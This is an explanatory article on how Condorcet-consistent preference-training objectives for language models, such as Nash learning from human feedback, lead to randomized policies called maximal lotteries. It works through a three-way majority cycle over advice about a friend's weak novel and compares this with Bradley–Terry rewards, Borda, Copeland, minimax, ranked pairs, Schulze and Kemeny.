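# Why Condorcet-consistent training objectives lead language models to randomize their answers

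## Majority preferences, cycles and the distribution behind a reply

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, first learn to continue text. Their developers then train them on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. This second stage has to combine conflicting judgements into the behaviour of a single model. It is in effect an election among possible answers, and researchers have begun to analyse it with social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting.

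A method is *Condorcet-consistent* if it always selects the answer that beats every other answer in a head-to-head majority vote, when there is one. The name comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in eighteenth-century France that such an answer should win. He also found that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, as in rock-paper-scissors, so that no answer beats all the others. Several recent training methods are Condorcet-consistent, and when majority preferences form a cycle, their mathematical solution is a probability distribution over answers. A model that reached this solution could give different advice to two people who typed the same question.

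### One draw from a distribution

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and appends it. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens drawn at each step gives the probability of the whole reply, so for any given prompt the model fixes a probability distribution over all the replies it could write. This distribution is called the model's *policy*. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) use the word in this sense in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work on voting and AI training, and they count the earlier turns of a conversation as part of the prompt.

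A user sees one sampled reply, which doesn't show whether the model would give the same advice 99 times out of 100 or only 30. She would have to ask again in fresh conversations to find out. Much of the variation she would then see is trivial, since the same advice can be given in different words, in a different order, or at a different length. She cares about the probability of the advice, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the replies that give it.

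### From comparisons to majorities

Preference training changes the policy using comparisons between answers. An annotator reads a prompt and two replies and marks the better one. Across many annotators, each pair of answers has a *preference probability*, which Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, explain as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers one answer to the other. If 65 people in 100 prefer A to B, the preference probability of A over B is 0.65 and, leaving ties aside, that of B over A is 0.35. The difference, here 0.30, is the *majority margin* of A over B, and the margin of B over A is its negative, −0.30. *The Marquis de Condorcet*, a page from the online voting service CIVS, gives the same quantity in ballots, as the number that rank one candidate above another minus the number with the opposite ranking.

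The meaning of a 65 to 35 split in votes depends on the question. If the prompt asks for the year of a battle, some voters are presumably wrong, and it makes sense to treat their votes as noise around a truth that everyone is trying to report. Halpern and colleagues observe that standard training treats all disagreement this way. But on a question of tact or taste, the minority may want a different answer, and the training procedure then acts as a voting rule, whether or not its designers thought of it as one.

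Nobody measures these probabilities for every pair, because a model can write an unlimited number of replies. The annotators are a small sample of the eventual users, and they judge a tiny fraction of the possible pairs. Developers therefore train another model to predict the judgements, including those for replies, prompts and people outside the data. The theory usually starts from the true probabilities, as if every user had judged every pair.

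A *Condorcet winner* is an answer that a majority prefers to each of the other answers. It need not be the most popular first choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has an example with 21 voters and four candidates in which one candidate wins all three head-to-head contests, by 13 to 8, 11 to 10 and 14 to 7, although only six voters rank that candidate first. Plurality voting, which counts first choices, elects a candidate whom eight voters rank first and 13 rank last. The Borda count, which in effect adds up a candidate's votes over all the head-to-head contests, elects a third candidate, who loses to the Condorcet winner by one vote but benefits from beating the fourth candidate 21 to 0. So neither plurality nor Borda is Condorcet-consistent. Condorcet and Borda themselves disagreed about whether a voting rule should be, and the dispute continues.

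### Three things to say about a weak novel

Suppose someone types, "My friend has finished her first novel and wants my opinion. It isn't good. What should I tell her?" Suppose also that three kinds of answer are possible. Answer A is to tell her bluntly that the book does not work. Answer B is to criticize a few of the problems gently and encourage her. Answer C is to offer only praise.

Of the people whose preferences count, 40% rank the answers A, B, C because they want as much candour as possible. Another 35% rank them B, C, A because they want the friend to hear something useful but think a blunt verdict is cruel and worse than no criticism. The remaining 25% rank them C, A, B because they think a friend should either cheer or tell the truth, and that half-criticism does neither and leaves the writer guessing. The percentages are invented, though it is not hard to imagine people who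 hold each view.

| Share of people | Ranking, best first | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| 35% | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| 25% | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | | A, 65 to 35 | B, 75 to 25 | C, 60 to 40 |
| Majority margin | | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The blunt verdict beats gentle criticism 65 to 35, because the 40% and the 25% both rank it higher. Gentle criticism beats praise with the votes of the 40% and the 35%, and praise beats the blunt verdict with the votes of the 35% and the 25%. This is a *majority cycle*, so there is no Condorcet winner.

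Each person's ranking is an ordinary list from best to worst, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Psychologists have long argued over whether real people are always this consistent, but Munos and colleagues note that even when every individual is consistent in this way, the population's average preferences may not be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Condorcet held that a voter whose own preferences ran in a circle was inconsistent and that a voting method should ignore him. That remedy doesn't help in the case of the novel, because no individual's preferences there run in a circle.

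The contradiction arises because each majority consists of different people. Everyone in the example is in the majority in two contests and in the minority in one; the 40%, for instance, are outvoted only in the contest between praise and the blunt verdict. This is the Condorcet paradox. A person with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a three-way cycle, so the three majorities can total at most 200%, an average of two thirds. The majorities in the example, 65%, 75% and 60%, reach that limit.

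The cycle depends more on the rankings than on the precise shares. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, work through the same three rankings with arbitrary shares, and the majorities form a cycle whenever each group makes up less than half of the population. But if the 25% who like praise best had put gentle criticism second and the blunt verdict last, gentle criticism would have beaten the blunt verdict by 60 to 40 and praise by 75 to 25. A Condorcet-consistent rule would then have to select gentle criticism, although only 35% put it first. In that version everyone judges the answers along one scale from harsh to kind, whereas the cycle in the original example depends on the 25% not doing so.

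A cycle among some of the answers does not rule out a winner either. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, give an example with four answers. Three form a cycle, with majorities of 51%, 51% and 54%, and the fourth beats each of them, with majorities of 53%, 52% and 51%. In the novel example, the fourth answer might be the suggestion to ask the friend what sort of feedback she wants. A Condorcet-consistent rule selects that answer despite the cycle among the other three, and the hard case is when no answer beats all the others.

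### One score per answer

The standard way to train on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model to assign a single number, the reward, to every reply to a prompt, so that the gap between two rewards predicts what share of people prefer one reply to the other. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that y is preferred to z at 1/(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))), where r is the reward. Equal rewards mean an even split, and a gap of about 1.1 means 75 to 25. The developers then adjust the language model to maximize the reward of its replies minus a penalty for moving away from the *reference policy*, the model before preference training. The weaker the penalty, the more probability the model puts on the reply with the highest reward.

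Numerical rewards cannot reproduce a cycle of majority preferences. If A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A scores higher than C, even if most people prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows this using the gaps in reward from A to B to C and back to A, which must add up to zero because the loop ends where it began. To reproduce the majorities about the novel, the reward of A would have to exceed that of B by 0.62, B would have to exceed C by 1.10, and C would have to exceed A by 0.41, but those gaps add up to about 2.1.

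Liu and colleagues prove that, ties aside, answers can be scored so that the one a majority prefers in each pair scores higher, even slightly, if and only if there is no majority cycle. When there is a cycle, a different formula would therefore not help.

Reward training still returns scores when there is a cycle, but they get at least one majority wrong. If the data contain each of the three pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry scores that best fit the novel example rank gentle criticism first, the blunt verdict second and praise third. They imply that about 52% of people prefer gentle criticism to the blunt verdict, when only 35% do, and that about 57% prefer the blunt verdict to praise, when 40% do, so two of the three majorities are reversed. This is the Borda order, which ranks answers by their average share of the vote against the alternatives in the data. Gentle criticism averages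 55%, the blunt verdict 52.5% and praise 42.5%. Halpern and colleagues set out the proof that Bradley–Terry training always produces this order when there is unlimited data and no restriction on the scores.

Which pairs of answers annotators compare can therefore determine which answer scores highest. Pásztor and colleagues point out that if annotators compare only A with B and B with C, A scores highest. By the same reasoning, B scores highest if nobody compares A with B, and C scores highest if nobody compares B with C.

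Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores. According to Halpern and colleagues, this amounts to ranking answers by the number of head-to-head contests they win, which is called the Copeland rule. The rule is Condorcet-consistent because a Condorcet winner wins every contest and no other answer can. But in the novel example, each answer wins once, so the rule produces a three-way tie.

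The alternative is to drop the score and train a preference model, as Munos and colleagues do. The model takes two replies and estimates the preference probability for that pair. Its estimates don't have to fit a ranking, so it can represent a cycle. But knowing what people prefer doesn't determine what the assistant should write. Whichever of the three answers it gives about the novel, a majority prefers one of the others: 60% prefer praise to the blunt verdict, 65% prefer the blunt verdict to gentle criticism, and 75% prefer gentle criticism to praise. Condorcet consistency doesn't settle the choice because it applies only when there is a winner, and Pásztor and colleagues call the notion of an optimal policy ill-defined when there isn't one.

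When every answer loses to another, a rule that respects majorities can select a distribution over answers instead of a single one. The basic form of Nash learning from human feedback, a training method that Munos and colleagues propose, selects a distribution known as a maximal lottery. For the novel, this lottery gives the blunt verdict with probability 0.5, gentle criticism with 0.2 and praise with 0.3.

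## The preference game and its randomized solution

The probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 are the solution of a game. Two players each choose one of the three answers about the novel without seeing the other's choice. The first player's payoff is the majority margin of her answer over her opponent's, and his payoff is the negative of hers. If she picks the blunt verdict and he picks gentle criticism, she gains 0.30 and he loses 0.30. If they pick the same answer, both get zero. The game is *zero-sum* because the two payoffs always add to zero, and *symmetric* because the players could swap places without changing the game.

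| Her answer | He picks A | He picks B | He picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, blunt verdict | 0 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| B, gentle criticism | −0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C, praise | 0.20 | −0.50 | 0 |

The opponent in this game is hypothetical and stands for any answer, or mixture of answers, that someone might propose instead of the model's. Solving the game means finding a policy that no such proposal beats on average. The policy may be a *pure strategy*, which always gives the same answer, or a *mixed strategy*, which gives at least two answers with positive probability.

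Rock-paper-scissors is the same game with every margin equal to 1. A player who always picks rock loses to anyone who expects it. If she picks at random, with equal probability for each option, she wins, loses and draws equally often whatever her opponent does, so her average payoff is zero.

No other mixture is as safe. If r, p and s are a player's probabilities of choosing rock, paper and scissors, her average payoff is p − s against rock, s − r against paper and r − p against scissors. These payoffs add up to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is negative, and an opponent who knows her probabilities can pick that option and win on average. All three are zero only when r, p and s are equal.

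The equal mixture only breaks even against an opponent who always picks rock, while playing paper would win every time. A solution of the game has the best worst-case result, but another strategy may do better against a particular opponent.

### Why a solution always exists

M(a, b) is the majority margin of answer a over answer b, so M(b, a) = −M(a, b), a property called *skew-symmetry*. If the first player draws her answer from a distribution p and her opponent independently draws his from q, the expected margin M(p, q) is the sum of p(a) × q(b) × M(a, b) over all pairs of answers.

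Suppose the first player has to announce her strategy before her opponent chooses his. If she can only announce a single answer about the novel, her best choice is the blunt verdict. He replies with praise, and she loses 0.20. If he has to announce a single answer first, he also does best with the blunt verdict, and she gains 0.20, which is 0.40 better than her result from going first.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this advantage disappears when the players can announce mixed strategies. The player who goes first reveals her probabilities but not the answer she will draw. In any zero-sum game with finitely many options, the most she can guarantee herself by going first equals the most she can get by going second against an opponent who announces his best strategy. This result is the minimax theorem, and the common amount is called the *value* of the game.

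In a symmetric game the value is zero. Brandt (2022), in *Stochastic Choice and Dynamics based on Pairwise Comparisons*, derives this in one line:

max over p of min over q of M(p, q)
= min over q of max over p of M(p, q)
= min over q of max over p of −M(q, p)
= −(max over q of min over p of M(q, p)).

The first equality follows from the minimax theorem and the second from skew-symmetry. The third holds because the maximum of a negated quantity is the negative of that quantity's minimum. The last line is the negative of the top line with p and q swapped. Swapping the names doesn't change the value, so the value equals its own negative and must be zero.

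The first player therefore has a distribution p with M(p, q) ≥ 0 for every q, which is the definition of a maximal lottery. If ties count as half a win, a randomly chosen person prefers a reply drawn from p to one drawn from any rival policy at least half the time. We only need to check p against single answers, because its expected margin against a mixture is an average of its margins against the answers in that mixture.

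The proof requires only skew-symmetry of the margins. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, explicitly avoid assuming transitivity, so the result holds even if majority preferences form a cycle. The number of answers must be finite, which is true for a language model if replies have a maximum length, though the full table of margins would be far too large to write out.

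### Solving a three-way cycle

With a manageable list of answers, a linear program finds the lottery. The program chooses the probabilities p(a) and a number v so as to make v as large as possible, subject to two conditions:

- for every answer b, the sum over all answers a of p(a) × M(a, b) is at least v;
- the probabilities are at least zero and add up to 1.

The largest possible v is zero, so any probabilities that meet the conditions with v = 0 are a solution. Brandt notes that the time needed to compute one grows only polynomially with the number of answers.

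A three-way cycle doesn't need a computer. Let x be the margin of A over B, y the margin of B over C, and z the margin of C over A, all of them positive. The conditions are then:

- against A: z × p(C) ≥ x × p(B)
- against B: x × p(A) ≥ y × p(C)
- against C: y × p(B) ≥ z × p(A)

Multiply the condition against A by y, the one against B by z, and the one against C by x. The results link up into a chain:

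yz × p(C) ≥ xy × p(B) ≥ xz × p(A) ≥ yz × p(C).

The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal. Dividing them by xyz gives p(A)/y = p(B)/z = p(C)/x. Each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

In the novel example, A gets a probability proportional to 0.50, B to 0.20 and C to 0.30. These numbers happen to add up to 1, so they are the probabilities themselves. The expected margins confirm it:

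- against A: 0.2 × (−0.30) + 0.3 × 0.20 = −0.06 + 0.06 = 0
- against B: 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.3 × (−0.50) = 0.15 − 0.15 = 0
- against C: 0.5 × (−0.20) + 0.2 × 0.50 = −0.10 + 0.10 = 0

The formula also reproduces the maximal lottery in an example of Brandt's, where a beats b by a margin of 1, b beats c by 1/3 and c beats a by 2/3. The lottery selects a with probability 1/6, b with probability 1/3 and c with probability 1/2.

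The probability of the blunt verdict depends on the margin by which gentle criticism beats praise. That margin is wide, so a player who sometimes offers praise gives her opponent a reason to pick gentle criticism. Only the blunt verdict beats gentle criticism, so the more heavily praise loses to gentle criticism, the more often she has to pick the blunt verdict to compensate.

An answer can lose votes and become more probable. Suppose a quarter of the people who rank the blunt verdict first, gentle criticism second and praise third swap their top two. The majority for the blunt verdict over gentle criticism shrinks from 65% to 55%, and the other two majorities stay the same. The margins become 0.10, 0.50 and 0.20. Under the formula, the probability of the blunt verdict rises from 0.5 to 0.625, while gentle criticism gets 0.25 and praise 0.125. Brandt lists a weaker property that does hold.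 When more people come to prefer one answer to another, its probability never falls relative to the other's. Here the ratio of gentle criticism's probability to the blunt verdict's stays at 2 to 5, and praise loses probability to both.

A margin of m corresponds to a win rate of (1 + m)/2, so we can also compare the policies by how often a randomly chosen person prefers each policy's reply.

| Policy | Against A | Against B | Against C | Worst case |
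|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 65% | 40% | 40% |
| Always B | 35% | 50% | 75% | 35% |
| Always C | 60% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Equal chances | 48.3% | 46.7% | 55% | 46.7% |
| Maximal lottery | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

No policy can have a worst-case win rate above 50%, because every policy wins half the time against a copy of itself. The lottery reaches that limit, while the best fixed answer has a worst-case win rate of 40%. But the lottery's 50% is an average over draws, and each individual answer still loses to another.

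### When the solution is a single answer

Liu and colleagues prove that if no two answers tie, the game has a pure solution if and only if there is a Condorcet winner, and that the Condorcet winner is then the only solution. They state the theorem for Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only her own. The equilibrium strategies in this game are exactly the maximal lotteries, which allows a short proof.

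Suppose that always giving answer w is a solution. Then the margin of w over every other answer is at least zero, and since there are no ties, it is positive. So w is a Condorcet winner.

Suppose instead that w is a Condorcet winner. Its margin over every other answer is positive, so always giving w is a solution. Any other policy gives w with probability less than 1. Against w, it ties when it gives w and has a negative margin when it gives anything else, so its expected margin is negative and it is not a solution. Always giving w is therefore the only solution.

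The assumption about ties is necessary. If there are only two answers and people split evenly between them, both answers and every mixture of the two are solutions, but neither answer is a Condorcet winner.

If no two answers tie, a mixed solution includes at least three answers. If it included only two, one would beat the other. A rival who always gave the stronger answer would tie when the policy gave the same answer and win when it gave the weaker one, so the policy would lose on average. The third answer must beat the stronger of the two, as praise beats the blunt verdict.

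A cycle does not by itself produce a mixed solution. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a fourth answer beats all three members of a cycle. These are the win rates, with the answers relabelled D to G.

| | Against D | Against E | Against F | Against G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 50% | 51% | 46% | 47% |
| E | 49% | 50% | 51% | 48% |
| F | 54% | 49% | 50% | 49% |
| G | 53% | 52% | 51% | 50% |

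D, E and F form the cycle. Without G, the three-cycle formula would assign probability 1/6 to D, 2/3 to E and 1/6 to F. But G beats that mixture 52% of the time. Any probability left on D, E or F would lower the policy's win rate against G, so the solution is to answer G every time.

Liu and colleagues generalize this. When there are no ties, the answers can be divided into ranked groups. Each group is either a single answer or a set of answers that form a cycle, and every answer in a higher group beats every answer in a lower one. Only answers in the top group can have positive probability in the solution. If a policy put some probability on answers in lower groups, moving it to the top-group answers in proportion to their existing probabilities would produce a policy that beats the original. A policy with no probability in the top group would lose to any answer there.

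However, an answer can belong to the top group and still never be given. Liu and colleagues construct four answers that all lie on one cycle, in which every majority is two to one. The only solution gives three of them with probability one third each and never gives the fourth. The fourth answer beats one of the three but loses to the other two, so the mixture wins against it five times in nine.

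### How many answers and how many solutions

The *support* of a lottery is the set of answers to which it gives positive probability. Unless the margins satisfy some exact numerical coincidence, the support contains an odd number of answers. The lottery must have an expected margin of exactly zero against each answer in its support. Otherwise, since none of these margins can be negative, the lottery would have a positive expected margin against itself, which is impossible. These equations have a solution only if the determinant of the table of margins between the supported answers is zero. Skew-symmetry makes the determinant zero when the number of answers is odd, but an even number requires a coincidence. With two answers, for example, the determinant is the square of the margin between them, so it is zero only if they tie.

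The size of the support depends on where the preferences come from. Brandt reports that for random tables of margins, under fairly general symmetric distributions, maximal lotteries give positive probability to half of the answers on average. A model that had learned such a lottery over a thousand kinds of advice would give about 500 of them. But random tables lack the regularities of real opinions. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, cite simulations with up to 30 alternatives in which the support averaged fewer than four alternatives under various assumptions about voters.

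Dudík and colleagues sampled more than a million tables from comparisons of web-search rankings, using simulated users' clicks. The lottery never gave positive probability to more than five rankings. The number was one or three in the vast majority of tables, and five in fewer than 0.03%. These comparisons concern search results, and people may divide differently over advice to a friend, but the results show that having many options need not lead to many possible replies.

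An answer can win under conventional voting rules and still have zero probability in the maximal lottery. Dudík and colleagues give an example with five options. The fourth beats three of its four rivals, which makes it the Copeland winner, and has the highest average share of the vote, which makes it the Borda winner. The maximal lottery gives each of the first three options a probability of one third and the fourth zero, because the mixture of those three beats the fourth by a margin of about 0.03. Such cases were rare in the search data, where over 99.9% of the lotteries included at least one Copeland winner.

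There is usually only one maximal lottery. Laffond, Laslier and LeBreton (1997), in *A theorem on symmetric two-player zero-sum games*, prove that the solution is unique if every payoff between two different options is an odd integer. The payoffs meet this condition when the number of voters is odd and nobody abstains, because the difference between the votes for any two answers is then odd. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Brandt notes that tables with several solutions have measure zero, so if the margins were drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability of more than one solution would be zero.

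Ties can create additional solutions, and near a tie a small change in opinion can change the lottery abruptly. In the four-answer example, G beats F by 51% to 49%, and the model always gives G. If opinion shifted to an exact tie between them, any policy that gave G with a probability between 1/3 and 1, and otherwise gave F, would be a solution. If 50.1% preferred F, the only solution would give F with a probability of about 0.65, G with 0.32 and E with 0.03. The probability of G would therefore fall from 1 to about 0.32 after little more than 1% of people changed their minds.

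### Several wordings of one answer

A language model's candidate replies contain many near-copies of the same advice. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of copies depends as much on how developers sampled and filtered the candidates as on what people prefer. Developers can often find and merge exact duplicates before training, but near-copies are harder to handle.

Duplicates can change the result of a Borda count. In the novel example, gentle criticism leads with an average of 55%, against 52.5% for the blunt verdict. If we add a second wording of gentle criticism that everyone regards as equivalent to the first, the blunt verdict has two opponents that it beats 65 to 35, and its average rises to 56.7%. Each version of gentle criticism averages 53.3%, because it ties with the other at 50%. The blunt verdict moves into first place although nobody has changed their mind. It would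 also become the highest-scoring answer in Bradley–Terry training if every pair were compared equally often. Under the Copeland rule, the duplicate turns a three-way tie into a win for the blunt verdict, which now wins two contests while every other answer wins one.

The maximal lottery still assigns probability 0.5 to the blunt verdict and 0.3 to praise. The two wordings of gentle criticism share the remaining 0.2, and any division between them is a solution. Dudík and colleagues consider this robustness to duplicates particularly important when many options may be identical.

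People usually have some preference between two wordings. Brandl and colleagues show that if everyone ranks a group of variants next to each other, the lottery first assigns the group its total and then divides it as if the variants were the only options. With two variants, the one a majority prefers gets the whole 0.2, even if the majority is 51%. With three variants whose majorities form a cycle, the three-cycle formula divides the 0.2 among them. The probabilities of the blunt verdict and praise stay the same in both cases.

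A different wording may also do slightly better or worse against the other answers. Suppose 36% of people prefer the new wording of gentle criticism to the blunt verdict, compared with 35% for the old one, and 74% prefer it to praise, compared with 75%. Suppose also that people are evenly split between the two wordings. The new wording then replaces the old one completely, but the mixture of advice barely changes, with probabilities of 0.5 for the blunt verdict, about 0.21 for gentle criticism and 0.29 for praise. The effect on the totals shrinks to zero as the two wordings' results against the other answers become more alike, provided that the original totals were unique.

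### From Kreweras to the von Neumann winner

Brandt traces the idea of a randomized Condorcet winner to a paper by Germain Kreweras, published in seminar proceedings in 1965. Fishburn (1984) studied the idea in more detail in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons* and introduced the term *maximal lottery*. He proposed constructing the lottery from the ballots and then drawing the winner from it. He showed that this procedure always selects a majority favourite when there is one and never selects a *Pareto-dominated* option, which roughly means an option to which everybody prefers the same alternative.

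Other researchers arrived at the same mathematics by studying tournaments, in which every option either beats or loses to every other. In the early 1990s, two groups independently proved that the game defined by a tournament has a unique solution. One was David Fisher and Jennifer Ryan, who were studying a generalized game of scissors, paper and stone, and the other was Gilbert Laffond, Jean-François Laslier and Michel Le Breton. Laffond's group proposed that the options with positive probability in the solution should count as the tournament's winners and called them the *bipartisan set*, a name that Brandt credits to Roger Myerson. Bhaskar Dutta and Laslier later extended the concept to ties and weighted comparisons and called it the *essential set*.

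Dudík and colleagues introduced the name *von Neumann winner* in 2015 while studying *dueling bandits*, the problem of how a system such as a search engine can learn from comparisons between pairs of options. Earlier methods had mostly assumed that one option beats all the others, and Dudík and colleagues wanted a goal that exists without that assumption. In their main setting, each player chooses a rule for responding to every possible query, and the guaranteed win rate of at least 50% holds on average over queries. Nash learning from human feedback uses the same kind of game to train a language model.

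The early versions can give different probabilities from the modern one. According to Brandl and colleagues, Kreweras, Fisher and Ryan, and Laffond and his co-authors used only the direction of each majority, not its size, while Fishburn's definition allowed both approaches. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, remark that researchers often overlook such differences. If only the direction counts, every three-way cycle becomes rock-paper-scissors, so each answer about the novel gets a probability of one third, and the worst-case win rate falls from 50% to 46.7%. Developers would get the same result if they took a majority vote on each pair before training a preference model, since the model would learn which answer wins each contest but not by how much.

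## Which requirement makes randomization necessary

Papers on Nash learning often conclude directly from the absence of a Condorcet winner that the policy should be randomized. According to *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), a deterministic policy cannot capture a lack of consensus. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) want the model to reflect the disagreement when preferences are cyclic, so they conclude that its training should imitate a voting rule that returns a distribution.

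Condorcet consistency alone doesn't make randomization necessary, because it doesn't specify what to choose when there is no Condorcet winner. A rule that selects the Condorcet winner when there is one, and a fixed default answer otherwise, is both Condorcet-consistent and deterministic. Voting theorists have proposed much better rules with both properties.

### Rules that pick one answer

*Minimax* selects the answer whose worst defeat is smallest. In the novel example, the blunt verdict loses only to praise, by a margin of 0.20. Gentle criticism loses by 0.30 and praise by 0.50, so minimax selects the blunt verdict.

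*Ranked pairs* goes through the majorities from largest to smallest, keeping each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already kept. It keeps the majorities for gentle criticism over praise (0.50) and for the blunt verdict over gentle criticism (0.30). It drops the majority for praise over the blunt verdict (0.20), so the blunt verdict ranks first.

The *Schulze* rule compares chains of majorities, and a chain is as strong as its smallest margin. The blunt verdict beats gentle criticism directly and reaches praise through gentle criticism, both with strength 0.30. Any chain back to the blunt verdict has to end with praise beating the blunt verdict, so the chain's strength is at most 0.20 and the blunt verdict wins again.

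The Kemeny rule selects the top answer in the ranking that agrees best with people's pairwise preferences. The ranking A, B, C agrees with 65% of people about A and B, 75% about B and C, and 40% about A and C, for a total score of 180. B, C, A scores 170, and no other ranking scores above 150.

All four rules select the blunt verdict because, in a three-way cycle, each overrides the narrowest majority. Copeland produces a tie, and a rule that uses the Borda count when there is no Condorcet winner selects gentle criticism. Developers who want a Condorcet-consistent assistant that always gives the same advice therefore have several rules to choose from.

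The four rules can disagree when there are more than three answers. Suppose a fourth answer is to pretend not to have read the book, and that 49% of people like this best while 51% like it least. It loses to each of the other answers by 51 to 49, but minimax now selects it because its worst defeat is narrower than any other answer's. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (Brandt, Geist and Peters, 2016) calls selecting an answer that loses to every other a well-documented flaw of minimax. Ranked pairs, Schulze and Kemeny still select the blunt verdict, and the maximal lottery still gives the original answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 and the new one zero.

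### No rival wins on average

One requirement that does force randomization is that no rival policy should have a positive expected margin against the model's policy. This condition defines a maximal lottery, and no single answer meets it in a cycle like the one about the novel. The requirement is stronger than Condorcet consistency.

Minimax selects the single answer with the best worst-case margin, and the same criterion applied to distributions over answers selects the maximal lottery. Someone who accepts the reasoning behind minimax therefore needs a separate objection to randomizing to justify always giving a single answer.

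However, "no rival wins on average" describes one randomly chosen person comparing one reply from each policy. The lottery might not win a referendum against a policy of always offering praise if each person voted for the policy whose reply she would more often prefer.

- The 40% who rank praise last would vote for the lottery, which gives them something better 70% of the time.
- The 35% who rank gentle criticism first would vote for praise. The lottery gives them something better 20% of the time and something worse 50% of the time.
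- The 25% who rank praise first would also vote for it.

Praise would win a majority vote against the lottery by 60 to 40, but the expected margin is zero because it measures how often each person prefers one reply to the other. The lottery's reply is preferred with probability 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28, and praise is preferred with probability 0.35 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.28. Brandl and colleagues point out that Richard Zeckhauser found cycles in majority votes between lotteries in 1969, and that these difficulties disappear if expected majorities replace ordinary ones. The maximal lottery's guarantee depends on that replacement, which a person who cares about ordinary majorities may not accept.

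### Equal treatment of people and answers

A second argument for randomizing is based on fairness. Voting theorists call a rule *anonymous* if it treats all voters alike and *neutral* if it treats all options alike. Brandt and colleagues note that a rule that always returns a single winner cannot be both.

The simplest case is an even split between two answers, but a three-way cycle can be just as symmetric. Suppose one third of people rank the answers A, B, C, one third B, C, A, and one third C, A, B. If we rename A to B, B to C and C to A, the first group's ranking becomes the second's, the second's becomes the third's, and the third's becomes the first's. Since the groups are equally large, the population has the same mix of rankings as before.

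A neutral rule that selected A before the renaming would have to select B after it. But an anonymous rule has to make the same choice both times because the population is the same. No single answer satisfies both conditions, and a distribution satisfies them only if it gives A, B and C a probability of one third each.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this case with three imaginary people, Ana, Bob and Carla, whose rankings of red, green and blue form such a cycle. A small language model trained by standard RLHF answered green every time, although nothing in the preferences favoured green. A second copy, trained with a method that approximates maximal lotteries, gave each colour about a third of the time.

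The symmetry argument is sound, but it requires randomization only when there is an exact tie, and it would require the same of a Borda count. In the novel example, the groups make up 40%, 35% and 25% of the population, so renaming the answers produces a different population. Minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze and Kemeny are all anonymous and neutral, and they all select the blunt verdict. The symmetry argument therefore cannot explain why a model should randomize when the shares are unequal, let alone why the probabilities should be 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

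The argument applies to more cases if the rule ignores the size of each majority, as Copeland does. Such a rule treats every three-way cycle like the symmetric one, so it has to produce a tie if it is neutral. Developers who take a majority vote on each pair before training therefore create ties that the original votes would have broken.

Ties also don't have to lead to randomization in the final product. According to Brandt and colleagues, social choice theorists usually let the rule return a set of tied winners and assume that some other procedure breaks the tie. A developer might break it by choosing the shortest answer or the one closest to a written policy on honesty. That violates neutrality, but neutrality is easier to defend for election candidates than for pieces of advice, which nobody has to treat equally.

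### Removing answers and merging groups

Other requirements concern what happens when the set of answers or the set of people changes. They force randomization even without exact ties.

Whichever answer in the cycle the assistant always gives, removing an answer it never gives can make a different one win. Suppose it always gives the blunt verdict, and its developers filter out gentle criticism. Only the blunt verdict and praise remain, and 60% of people prefer praise, so a Condorcet-consistent rule now has to select praise. Similarly, if the assistant always gives gentle criticism, removing praise makes the blunt verdict win, and if it always offers praise, removing the blunt verdict makes gentle criticism win.

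Maximal lotteries avoid this problem because, as Brandt notes, a lottery remains maximal when we remove answers to which it gives zero probability. The lottery about the novel gives all three answers some probability, so it has no unused answer to remove. A supporter of ranked pairs could reply that gentle criticism is relevant, because the blunt verdict ranks above praise by beating gentle criticism, which beats praise by a wide margin. If those comparisons are evidence about which answer is better, it is reasonable that removing gentle criticism could change the choice.

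Similarly, *population-consistency* requires that if a rule makes the same choice for two separate groups of people, it also makes that choice for the two groups combined. Suppose a company surveys 100 people in each of two countries. In the first country, the preferences match the novel example. In the second, 55 people rank the answers A, C, B and 45 rank them C, A, B. Answer A, the blunt verdict, is the Condorcet winner in the second country, and minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze and Kemeny select it in both countries.

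| | First country | Second country | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise against the blunt verdict | 60–40 | 45–55 | 105–95 |
| Praise against gentle criticism | 25–75 | 100–0 | 125–75 |
| Choice of the four rules | blunt verdict | blunt verdict | praise |

Praise beats both alternatives in the combined population, so every Condorcet-consistent rule has to select it there. The company would get the blunt verdict if it trained on either set of data alone, but praise if it trained on the two combined.

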